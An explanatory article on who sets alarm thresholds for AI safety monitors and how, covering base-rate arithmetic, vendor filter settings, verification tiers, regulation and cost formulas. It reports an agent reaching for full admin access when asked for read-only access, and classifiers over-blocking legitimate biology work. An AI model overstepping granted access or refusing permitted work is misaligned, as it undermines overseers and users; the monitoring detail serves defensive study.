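# Who sets the alarm threshold of an AI safety monitor, and how

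## What a threshold is and what it decides

An AI safety monitor is a program that reads the messages going into an AI system, the answers coming out, or the actions the system is about to take, and scores how dangerous they are. Most monitors are classifiers (models that learn from labelled examples to sort cases into categories) or language models with written instructions for judging. Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the monitor raises an alarm and the company blocks an answer or calls in a human reviewer. Anything that scores lower goes through as normal.

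Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also stops more people who meant no harm, and raising it does the reverse. A monitor could avoid this tradeoff only by scoring every harmful case above every harmless one, which real monitors do not do.

### Three kinds of monitor

A content filter evaluates one piece of text or one image. OpenAI offers developers a free one, and its guide gives the example of a frame from a war film, which the filter scores above 0.8 for violence on a scale from 0 to 1. A film archive would presumably allow the image, but a homework app for children might block it.

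A misuse detector looks at what a person is doing with the system, often over a whole conversation or several, because a message that looks innocent on its own can be part of a suspicious pattern. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems search ChatGPT use for signs that someone is planning violence, and trained staff then read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation.

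Other monitors check the actions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built such a monitor into its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the monitor stopped it.

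The kinds overlap in practice. Anthropic runs several classifiers on the same conversation, each detecting one type of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the results can change an answer immediately or lead to action against the account.

### What an alarm sets off

Users may never notice some responses. For example, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt that steer it away from writing spam. A block stops the answer or action. A fallback sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, and Anthropic uses this heavily for its Claude Fable models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that an Opus model answers many requests about offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work that could serve a medicine or a weapon), with a notice to the user, while attempts to extract the model's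 reasoning are blocked with no fallback. In Claude Code, the monitor blocks a single action and the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

Other alarms go to people. A reviewer may dismiss the case, or the company may warn the user, limit the account or close it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists all of these outcomes, along with a way to appeal. In the most serious cases, OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". No score triggers that report directly, since human review and a deeper investigation come first, but the threshold determines which conversations reach that review.

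### Scores and calibration

The simplest thresholds sit on a scale with only a few steps. Microsoft grades hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high, and its default filter for text models blocks anything at medium or above. OpenAI's filter uses a finer scale, returning a number between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. A developer who dislikes the flag's cut-off can ignore the flag and apply another threshold to the numbers.

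A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 are harmful. OpenAI used to warn developers not to interpret its moderation scores as probabilities, according to documentation quoted in Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*. OpenAI's current guide describes the scores as the model's confidence.

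A monitor can be badly calibrated and still rank cases correctly. If every score and the threshold are halved, the same cases raise an alarm. So nobody can tell whether a threshold of 0.5 is strict or lax without knowing which monitor it belongs to. Most monitors give more dangerous cases higher scores, so raising the threshold means fewer alarms. But in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), low scores indicate danger and the alarm goes off when the score drops below the threshold, so raising it means more alarms.

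### The two errors and how to count them

Every case that passes through a monitor ends in one of four ways. A harmful case either raises an alarm, which is what the monitor is for, or raises none and becomes a missed harm. A harmless case either passes or sets off a false alarm. Three rates follow from these counts, and they differ in what one divides by:

- The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm.
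- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are about real harm.

People often confuse the last two. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless cases set off an alarm, not that 1% of alarms are false. Nearly all of the alarms could still be false.

Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the Claude Code monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions, also from real sessions, for a detection rate of 83%. With so few dangerous cases, one more miss would lower that rate by almost two percentage points.

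A false-alarm rate also depends on the traffic being monitored. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that guard a model against attempts to extract dangerous scientific knowledge. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Two companies could run the same monitor at the same threshold and report very different rates if one served mostly schoolchildren and the other mostly chemists.

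The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* counts a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any step of a safe sequence, so longer sequences have more chances to trigger one. If each message had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a conversation of 40 messages would have about a 2% chance of at least one. Messages in a real conversation are not independent, so the true figure would differ.

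### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives a monitor one detection rate and one false-alarm rate, and that pair is called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so it shows all of a monitor's operating points.

The curve's two ends are the same for every monitor. If the threshold is too high for any score to reach, nothing raises an alarm, and the detection and false alarm rates are both zero. At the lowest threshold everything raises an alarm, and both rates are 100%. A monitor that guessed at random would trace a straight line between these ends. A useful monitor's curve bends above that line, towards the corner where it detects everything and raises no false alarms. The curve shows which combinations of the two rates are available. Choosing one requires judging how bad a missed detection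 is compared with a false alarm, and a simple formula can turn that judgement into a threshold.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This area is a fair measure of the monitor, but it gives very little information about the threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a study of monitors for image classifiers, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) note that a large area suggests a good threshold exists, but that a good monitor with a poor threshold can still leave the system unsafe. In 116 of their 864 experiments, a standard automatic search chose a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image in the test set.

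OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) leaves a similar gap. For each category, it reports the area under a curve of precision against detection rate, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer cannot work out from those numbers how often the yes-or-no flag will be wrong.

Two operating points may also lie on different curves. The Claude Code monitor begins with a fast check that has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and misses 6.6% of the dangerous actions. The 0.4% and 17% quoted earlier are the same two rates for the whole system, in which a slower check that reasons step by step re-examines whatever the fast one flags (a cascade). Adding the second check reduced false alarms and increased misses, as raising a threshold would.

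### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is one in 100,000. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 90 of the harmful conversations. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 100,000, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is for a harmful conversation.

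If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.05% and the detection rate stayed the same, about 5,000 false alarms would remain and precision would still be under 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

| False-alarm rate | Harms caught | Harms missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 10 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
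| 0.0009% | 90 | 10 | about 90 | 50% |

Better detection hardly helps. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations at the 0.05% rate would still have a precision just short of 2%. The formula shows why. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When *b* is tiny, b × d is tiny whatever the value of *d*, so the formula's result depends almost entirely on *f*. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict misconduct by language models, uses this formula to restate test results at a realistic base rate.

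In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, the automatic search of computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small installation that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, only about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". The fallacy in the title is ignoring the base rate when judging what an alarm means. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise an attack does. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but this conclusion does not depend on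 the exact numbers. Several of the systems whose test results he reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

Precision depends on the base rate, so a figure from one setting does not apply to another where attacks are more or less common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in a hundred is an attack, its precision is 47.6%. If one in a thousand is, the same arithmetic gives about 8%, although the ROC curve is unchanged. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of base rates, since the true one is rarely known. The base rate is especially hard to estimate for AI services, because missed harms trigger no alarm and so go uncounted.

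*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that high overall accuracy can hide a great deal of missed risk. In an extreme case, a monitor that never raised an alarm in the example would classify 99.999% of conversations correctly but catch nothing.

The 0.05% in the example is within reach of current systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers for weapons-related requests flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier generation. These flag rates include true alarms, but when harm is as rare as in the example, the flag rate is nearly the same as the false alarm rate.

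### Threshold, classifier and policy

A company that wants fewer alarms can move the threshold, retrain the classifier or rewrite the policy. Users may not be able to tell which it did.

The threshold is a single number, and changing it moves the monitor's operating point along its existing tradeoff curve between false alarms and missed harms. A change that removes false alarms risks missing more harms.

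Retraining the classifier or building a larger one changes the curve. *Constitutional Classifiers* compared classifiers of different sizes while holding their resistance to attack fixed, and the larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions. Changing the threshold on a smaller classifier could not have reduced false alarms without also lowering its resistance. But retraining can make an existing threshold unsuitable, because the new model may score the same message differently. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its filter and warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating.

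The policy describes in writing what the monitor should catch, so rewriting it changes which cases count as harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that in the traditional method, people label thousands of examples according to the policy and the classifier learns only from those labels, so changing the policy requires retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as input with each message, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

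Companies often change policy and classifier together. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a safety margin of requests that were very probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff then rewrote the classifier's rules, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier, and that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Its diagram shows a boundary moving to one side, which could also depict a threshold change, but Anthropic attributes the drop to the new rules and the retraining.

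Policy also decides what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic counts one when the classifier fires on content outside its rules, and those rules still cover dual-use research such as virology. A virologist who asks a legitimate question and gets the weaker model would see that as a false alarm, but by Anthropic's definition the monitor worked correctly. A company could lower its reported false-alarm rate by widening its definition of harm, without reducing the number of alarms users see.

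## Who has the power to set the threshold

Several parties share control over most monitors. The company that develops a model decides which dangers to screen for and how strict the built-in screening is. A business that builds a product on the model can usually adjust only some of the filters. Human reviewers judge alarms one at a time. A regulator can require a company to weigh false alarms against missed dangers and record its choice. Someone who runs a downloaded safety classifier on their own machines controls nearly everything about it.

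### What the developer keeps

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two layers of protection. The built-in layer guards against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. It is always on, and app builders cannot change it. They can set the thresholds for the other layer, which filters harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. Roughly, Google lets app builders decide about material that suits some products but not others, and keeps control over harms that could reach people far outside the product.

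According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but a business that wants the Mythos safeguards has to get into one of Anthropic's access programmes.

Developers also control the boundaries behind the labels that customers see. An Azure customer can choose to block violent content of medium severity, but Microsoft built the classifier that determines what counts as medium.

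### What a business can adjust

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, customers can set the threshold separately for each of the four harm categories, and separately for users' prompts and the model's answers. The default for text is medium, which any customer can tighten to also block low-severity content or loosen to block only high-severity content. Image models start at the stricter low setting. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or have it label content without blocking any. Only "managed customers" can apply for this full control, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones. Most businesses can therefore loosen the text filter by only one step.

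Microsoft gives customers more freedom over some other filters. For example, any customer can turn off the filter for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). But in certain uses, customers must keep some filters on to stay covered by Microsoft's copyright commitment, so a contract can discourage a change that the settings allow.

A customer can also weaken an agent's monitoring by accident. Microsoft calls a named set of filters a guardrail, and a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks users' messages and final answers for violence but doesn't check tool calls, so nothing scans the data that the agent sends to its tools or receives from them.

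The names of the settings can also mislead customers. Microsoft's newer documentation calls the Low setting "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", although Low flags everything from low severity upwards and High flags only high-severity content. A customer who relied on those labels to tighten the filter would choose High and loosen it.

Developers who use Google's Gemini models through its API (the interface that lets their software call the model) can set the safety filters to "block most", "block some", "block few" or "off". Google's *Safety settings* gives the default as off for Gemini 2.5 and later models, though core harms such as threats to child safety are blocked at every setting. Google once blocked "some" or "most" content by default, depending on the category. It later applied "block some" to all categories, then moved its newer stable models to "block none". Google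 now justifies leaving the extra filters off by the model's "inherent safety", so it relies on the model's own behaviour for most of what the filters used to catch.

Google's *Safety and content filters* says that turning the filter off on Google's cloud platform also stops it from returning safety ratings. A business that keeps the filter off therefore cannot use the filter's scores to work out later what a stricter threshold would have blocked.

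Google's two services also measure different things. The Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. The cloud platform's default method uses both probability and severity.

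Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running models from several companies, blocks content based on a classifier's confidence that it is harmful. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four filter strengths. Low blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, while High also blocks content classified as harmful with low confidence. "High" is therefore the strictest setting on Bedrock but the most lenient blocking setting on Azure, so a company that kept the same setting names when switching services could reverse its policy. Bedrock customers can also choose None, or have the filter detect harmful content without acting on it, as AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes. Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, written by a company that sells cloud-management software, lists the defaults in Amazon's console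 as medium for harmful content and high for attacks in users' prompts.

OpenAI's free moderation filter leaves the most decisions to the business. OpenAI's *Moderation* recommends treating the scores as signals for the application's own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". A developer can request scores along with a generated answer, but the model writes the answer regardless, and the developer's software has to control whether the user sees it. If the answer streams to the user as the model writes it, the scores arrive only when the answer is complete, so a business that wants to block answers must hold the text back until then. The check can also return an error instead of a score, so the business needs a rule for unscored text.

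This filter's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. An image sent on its own scores 0 in that category whatever it shows, so no threshold would make the filter flag it.

OpenAI applies its own threshold when it sets the filter's yes-or-no flag, but does not return that threshold with the results. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer wondered whether to allow images that the filter had flagged with a score under 50%. Another wanted OpenAI to include the threshold with each result so that developers would not have to guess it.

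| Filter | What the levels measure | Strictest setting | Default | Who can stop it blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure filter | Severity | Low | Medium for text, low for images | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Google's Gemini API | Probability of harm | Block most | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Any developer, except for core harms |
| AWS's Bedrock filter | Confidence | High | Medium for harmful content, according to Turbot | Any customer, by choosing None |
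| OpenAI's moderation filter | Confidence, from 0 to 1 | The developer's choice | A flag with an unstated cut-off | The developer, since the filter never blocks by itself |

### Running a classifier oneself

A company can avoid a vendor's settings by running an open-weight classifier, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Meta's Llama Guard reads a conversation and answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories of harm involved. A business that acts on the word alone has adopted a threshold without choosing it, because the model normally writes the word to which it assigns the higher probability. The paper *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani, Chi and colleagues, 2023) also describes how to get a score by reading off the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer. The business can then set its own threshold on that score.

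Google's ShieldGemma works in much the same way. The model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a written policy, and the score is computed from the relative probabilities of the two words (Zeng, Liu, Mullins and colleagues, 2024, *ShieldGemma*).

Whoever runs such a classifier can change the threshold, rewrite the policy, retrain the model or stop using it, and neither Meta nor Google has a technical way to prevent this. The operator also takes on all the work, including checking whether the scores are calibrated. A business without labelled examples from its own traffic has little basis for choosing between a threshold of 0.3 and one of 0.7.

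### Different thresholds for different users

Two people can ask for the same working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), one to test an employer's systems and the other to break into a stranger's. A monitor that reads only the request cannot tell the two people apart. Verification programmes check who is asking and loosen the safeguards for people who pass.

This could work because the base rates differ between groups. Suppose that one in 100 exploit requests from the general public is malicious, and that a monitor catches 90% of those while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. About 15% of its alarms would be real. If only one in 10,000 requests from vetted professionals is malicious, the same monitor at the same threshold would be right in about one alarm in 560, so nearly everyone it stopped would be doing their job.

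Anthropic outlined this approach in October 2024. It planned to vet partners for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, and this vetting would compensate for weaker safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists monitoring and access control as separate safeguards. A verification programme connects the two, because a person's access determines how strict the monitoring is.

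Companies explain what changes for verified users more clearly than how they change it. Anthropic offers "reduced blocking classifiers" and OpenAI offers "lower classifier-based refusals". Either phrase could mean a higher threshold, fewer forbidden topics or both. In each case, verified users get fewer false alarms, and the company accepts a greater risk that a harmful request from one of them will get through.

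Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which replaced a single level of access in October 2026:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access adds authorised break-ins and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, with at most 25 users. Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government, which also had a part in the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

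Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities stay forbidden in every tier, and the programme does not loosen Anthropic's biology safeguards. Approved users may still trigger some false alarms. On Anthropic's enterprise plan, the customer's own administrator must also assign the looser safeguards to a group of staff before anyone gets them.

Anthropic can refuse an organisation for reasons unrelated to its conduct. It considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

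Vetting, like a monitor, makes mistakes. A small penetration-testing firm without industry credentials, such as an accreditation or credit for discovering a flaw, must have been a registered business for at least a year to get Red Team Access. If such a firm were competent but only six months old, it would be refused, which amounts to a false alarm. It could still get Defense Access, but would keep running into blocks on its penetration testing.

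OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates its access levels with a request to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With default safeguards, OpenAI's system flagged the chat or GPT-5.5 offered a safer alternative. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, built the tools for such an attack and tried them on a local copy. A threshold cannot explain all of this difference, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive.

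The current programme has two levels above the standard one, called Blue and Red, and individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI gives Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer and stronger model, it loosens the safeguards only for Red users. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables it, and in OpenAI's programming app the user must then switch it on for the request.

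An account with loosened safeguards is worth stealing, so both companies require better security from its owner. OpenAI requires individuals to sign up with a physical security key, and Anthropic requires background checks on staff for its two higher tiers. These requirements support the base-rate argument, which fails if the person using the account is not the one the company vetted.

Biologists have had fewer options. Anthropic conceded in August 2026 that the fallbacks on dual-use requests still made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. It announced the same month that it was working with the US government on a programme to give life sciences professionals access to Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes an invite-only Life Sciences Verification Program through which vetted researchers can seek reduced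 biology safeguards. Anthropic also offered possible exemptions from its biology classifiers to projects in a grant programme for rare diseases.

### What a reviewer can change

A human reviewer decides individual cases and normally has no say over the threshold. Reviewers therefore have much more power over false alarms than over missed harms, because given enough time they can dismiss the harmless cases flagged when the threshold is too low, but they never see the dangerous cases missed when it is too high. They may also have a slower influence if the company uses their verdicts as labels when it next trains the classifier.

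Staff at the business or at the company that provides the model may review flagged content. On Azure, Microsoft looks for patterns of abuse in a customer's traffic, including how often harmful content appears and how severe it is, and its authorised employees may then assess the flagged material.

Who gets a looser threshold can also depend on whether humans can review the monitor's flags. Anthropic requires human review of automated flags by default for everyone in its cyber programme, but Bedrock does not yet support such review. For now, Anthropic offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations that already have an exemption from its data retention rules.

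### What a regulator can require

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, addresses the tradeoff between missed detections and false alarms in its guidance for online services. Its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2024) recommend that some services scan for known images of child sexual abuse using perceptual hash matching. This technique gives each image a short fingerprint, with similar images getting similar fingerprints, and compares it with those of known illegal images. The service has to decide how close a match must be. If it accepts only near-identical fingerprints, it will miss edited copies, and if it accepts looser matches, it will flag innocent pictures.

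Ofcom's codes call for an appropriate balance between precision and recall (the detection rate), but do not prescribe a number. In setting that balance, the service should consider the risk of such images on its platform, the proportion of detected content that turns out to be innocent, and how effective its systems are at finding those mistakes. Human moderators should also check an appropriate proportion of the matches.

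The service makes this choice and has to document it. Under section 23 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a provider must keep a written record of the measures it takes from the codes. It may use other measures, but then it must record what they are and how they meet its duties under the Act. The service has these duties even if it bought the matching software from someone else.

The codes cover services where users share content with one another, so most AI monitors fall outside them. They still show how a regulator can make someone answerable for a threshold without choosing it. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires online platforms to report the error rates of their automated moderation.

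### Whether the choice belongs to experts

Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about whether deciding that evidence is strong enough is a scientific judgement or a moral one. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence to be sufficient. How much is sufficient depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people would rightly demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

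Richard Jeffrey (1956) disagreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He held that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and that the people who have to act can combine those probabilities with their own values. Jeffrey pointed out that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for treating animals but too weak for vaccinating children, so a single verdict from the laboratory could not serve both purposes.

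Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so has judged the evidence for that hypothesis sufficient. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in a claim is different from accepting a second claim about that confidence.

Much of this applies to monitors. Flagging a message means accepting the hypothesis "this message is dangerous" as established well enough to act on. Jeffrey's point about the vaccine is also a good argument for adjustable filters, since a film archive and a children's homework app can use the same violence score and reasonably block at different levels. OpenAI's moderation filter comes close to his division of labour, with OpenAI supplying the scores and the business deciding what to do about them.

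Automatic blocking makes his reply harder to apply, because a monitor that must stop an answer within a second cannot report a probability to a person and wait. Someone has to decide beforehand which scores lead to a block, which is the value judgement Rudner described. But that person need not be the one who built the classifier. A business can choose a threshold once and let software apply it to millions of messages, so the need for speed does not by itself entitle the developer to choose.

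The division of labour requires calibrated scores. Azure's and Bedrock's levels are less useful to customers than a calibrated score would be, because the vendor has already decided where a level such as "medium" begins.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found value judgements at an earlier stage, before anyone has a probability to report. One of her main examples was research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Somebody has to classify the borderline slides before anyone can calculate a cancer rate, and either classification risks an error, overstating the danger or understating it.

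The people who label a monitor's training data face the same problem. If they mark borderline virology questions as dangerous, the classifier learns to give such questions high scores. A customer who raises the threshold to let them through will also let through other requests with similar scores, some of them dangerous. This is a stronger objection to Jeffrey than the speed of automatic blocking, because letting someone else set the threshold does not remove the developer's values from the scores. Publishing the labelling rules would at least let customers see those values.

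Jeffrey's reply also leaves open who should decide. The operator of a homework app answers to the children's parents and will hear their complaints, so it seems reasonable for the operator to set the violence threshold. But the victim of an exploit is usually neither the business nor its user. A business that set its own exploit threshold would be deciding how much danger strangers should face so that its users are interrupted less often.

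That is a good reason to keep the thresholds for severe harms out of customers' hands, as Google and Anthropic do, but it does not entitle either company to set them. Both earn money from the same users, and the strangers did not choose them either. A public authority has a better claim to speak for those strangers, but it sees much less of the traffic and would struggle to pick a number for a classifier that the developer keeps retraining. An arrangement like Ofcom's, in which the company picks the number and must record how it weighed the two errors, is a better fit for what each side knows than leaving the whole decision to either one.

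## Turning the costs of the two errors into a threshold

Anyone who can say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed harm can calculate the threshold with a short formula. Most of the difficulty is in working out how bad each kind of error is.

### What belongs in each cost

Victims bear most of the consequences when a monitor misses a harm. They may lose their savings to a scam or their files to ransomware, and some could die. The company running the AI system can also face lawsuits, regulators and a damaged reputation, but only if someone traces the harm to its product.

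The harm that matters for a threshold is the harm an alarm would have prevented, which can be far smaller than the harm done. Someone whose request for malware is blocked may reword it or download an open model instead. If blocking prevents only a tenth of the damage on average, a missed case should count as only a tenth of the damage. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. A drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, and has a 1% chance of causing an equally serious side effect, is worth giving only to people whose risk is at least 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

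When a monitor raises a false alarm, the user loses an answer or some time, or an agent's task stalls. False alarms can also harm people who never used the system, such as patients whose treatment arrives later because a monitor kept interrupting a drug researcher. The company loses goodwill and perhaps a subscriber. If alarms go to human reviewers, each one takes up their time, and the user loses some privacy because a stranger reads the conversation. In a security operations centre, where analysts check alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's network, a false alarm mainly adds to the analysts' work, as Chowdhury and Tanvir note in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026).

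These costs need not be in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness, but insists on measuring every cost from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the cost table in a widely used dataset of German loan applicants, which assigns a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. The bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash flow is the same and the two costs should be equal. The 1 is a lost profit, measured from a different baseline. A similar mistake with a monitor would be to count a useful answer twice, as a gain when the request passes and as a loss when the monitor blocks it.

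### The formula

Suppose the monitor is calibrated, so that a case with score *p* has a probability *p* of being harmful. Write C_FA for the cost of a false alarm and C_MH for the cost of a missed harm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm is a mistake if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Letting the case through is a mistake if it is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_MH. The alarm is the better choice when

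(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_MH

and solving for *p* gives the rule that Elkan derived:

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_MH)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a missed harm is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + R). When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. When a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad, it is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.0001.

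A company with that cost ratio should therefore stop a conversation that is 99.98% likely to be harmless. Similarly, Elkan points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Many false alarms therefore do not prove that a threshold is wrong, because the formula predicts low precision when harm is rare and very costly.

Chowdhury and Tanvir applied the rule to network security. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.0909. In simulations on a standard set of network records, applying this threshold to calibrated scores produced far lower total costs than escalating only alerts with a raw score of 0.7 or more, a rule they meant to represent overcautious analysts. Their system also escalates any alert with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, which they consider too uncertain to close.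 This extra rule changes nothing, because the 0.0909 threshold already escalates those alerts. The borderline cases are the ones with probabilities near 0.09.

The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount. Given these and Elkan's other figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A monitor that screens for both spam and weapons needs a separate threshold for each, even if its scores are equally reliable for both.

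### Why a fallback justifies a lower threshold

A user who gets a weaker model's answer loses less than one who gets a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives some idea of how much less. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it.

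The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. If we take it at face value, a refusal would have removed the user's 22.8% chance of success, while the fallback lowered it by 5.2 percentage points, a little under a quarter of that loss. If a false alarm does a quarter as much harm and nothing else changes, the cost ratio is four times as large. A ratio of 2,500 becomes 10,000, and the threshold drops from 0.0004 to 0.0001.

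But the weaker model may still help the attacker, so switching to it prevents less harm than refusing would. A fallback justifies a lower threshold only if it reduces the harm from a false alarm by a larger factor than it reduces the harm that a correct alarm prevents. That seems likely when the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has. It is much less likely for a phishing email, which the weaker model could write almost as well.

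### The same rule on the ROC curve

The formula contains no base rate because a calibrated score already reflects it. If harmful cases become rarer, every calibrated score should fall. Elkan gives the correction, which is easiest to state in odds (the probability that a case is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless). A case's new odds are its old odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old base-rate odds. This assumes that the mix of harmful and harmless cases has changed but that each kind looks the same as before.

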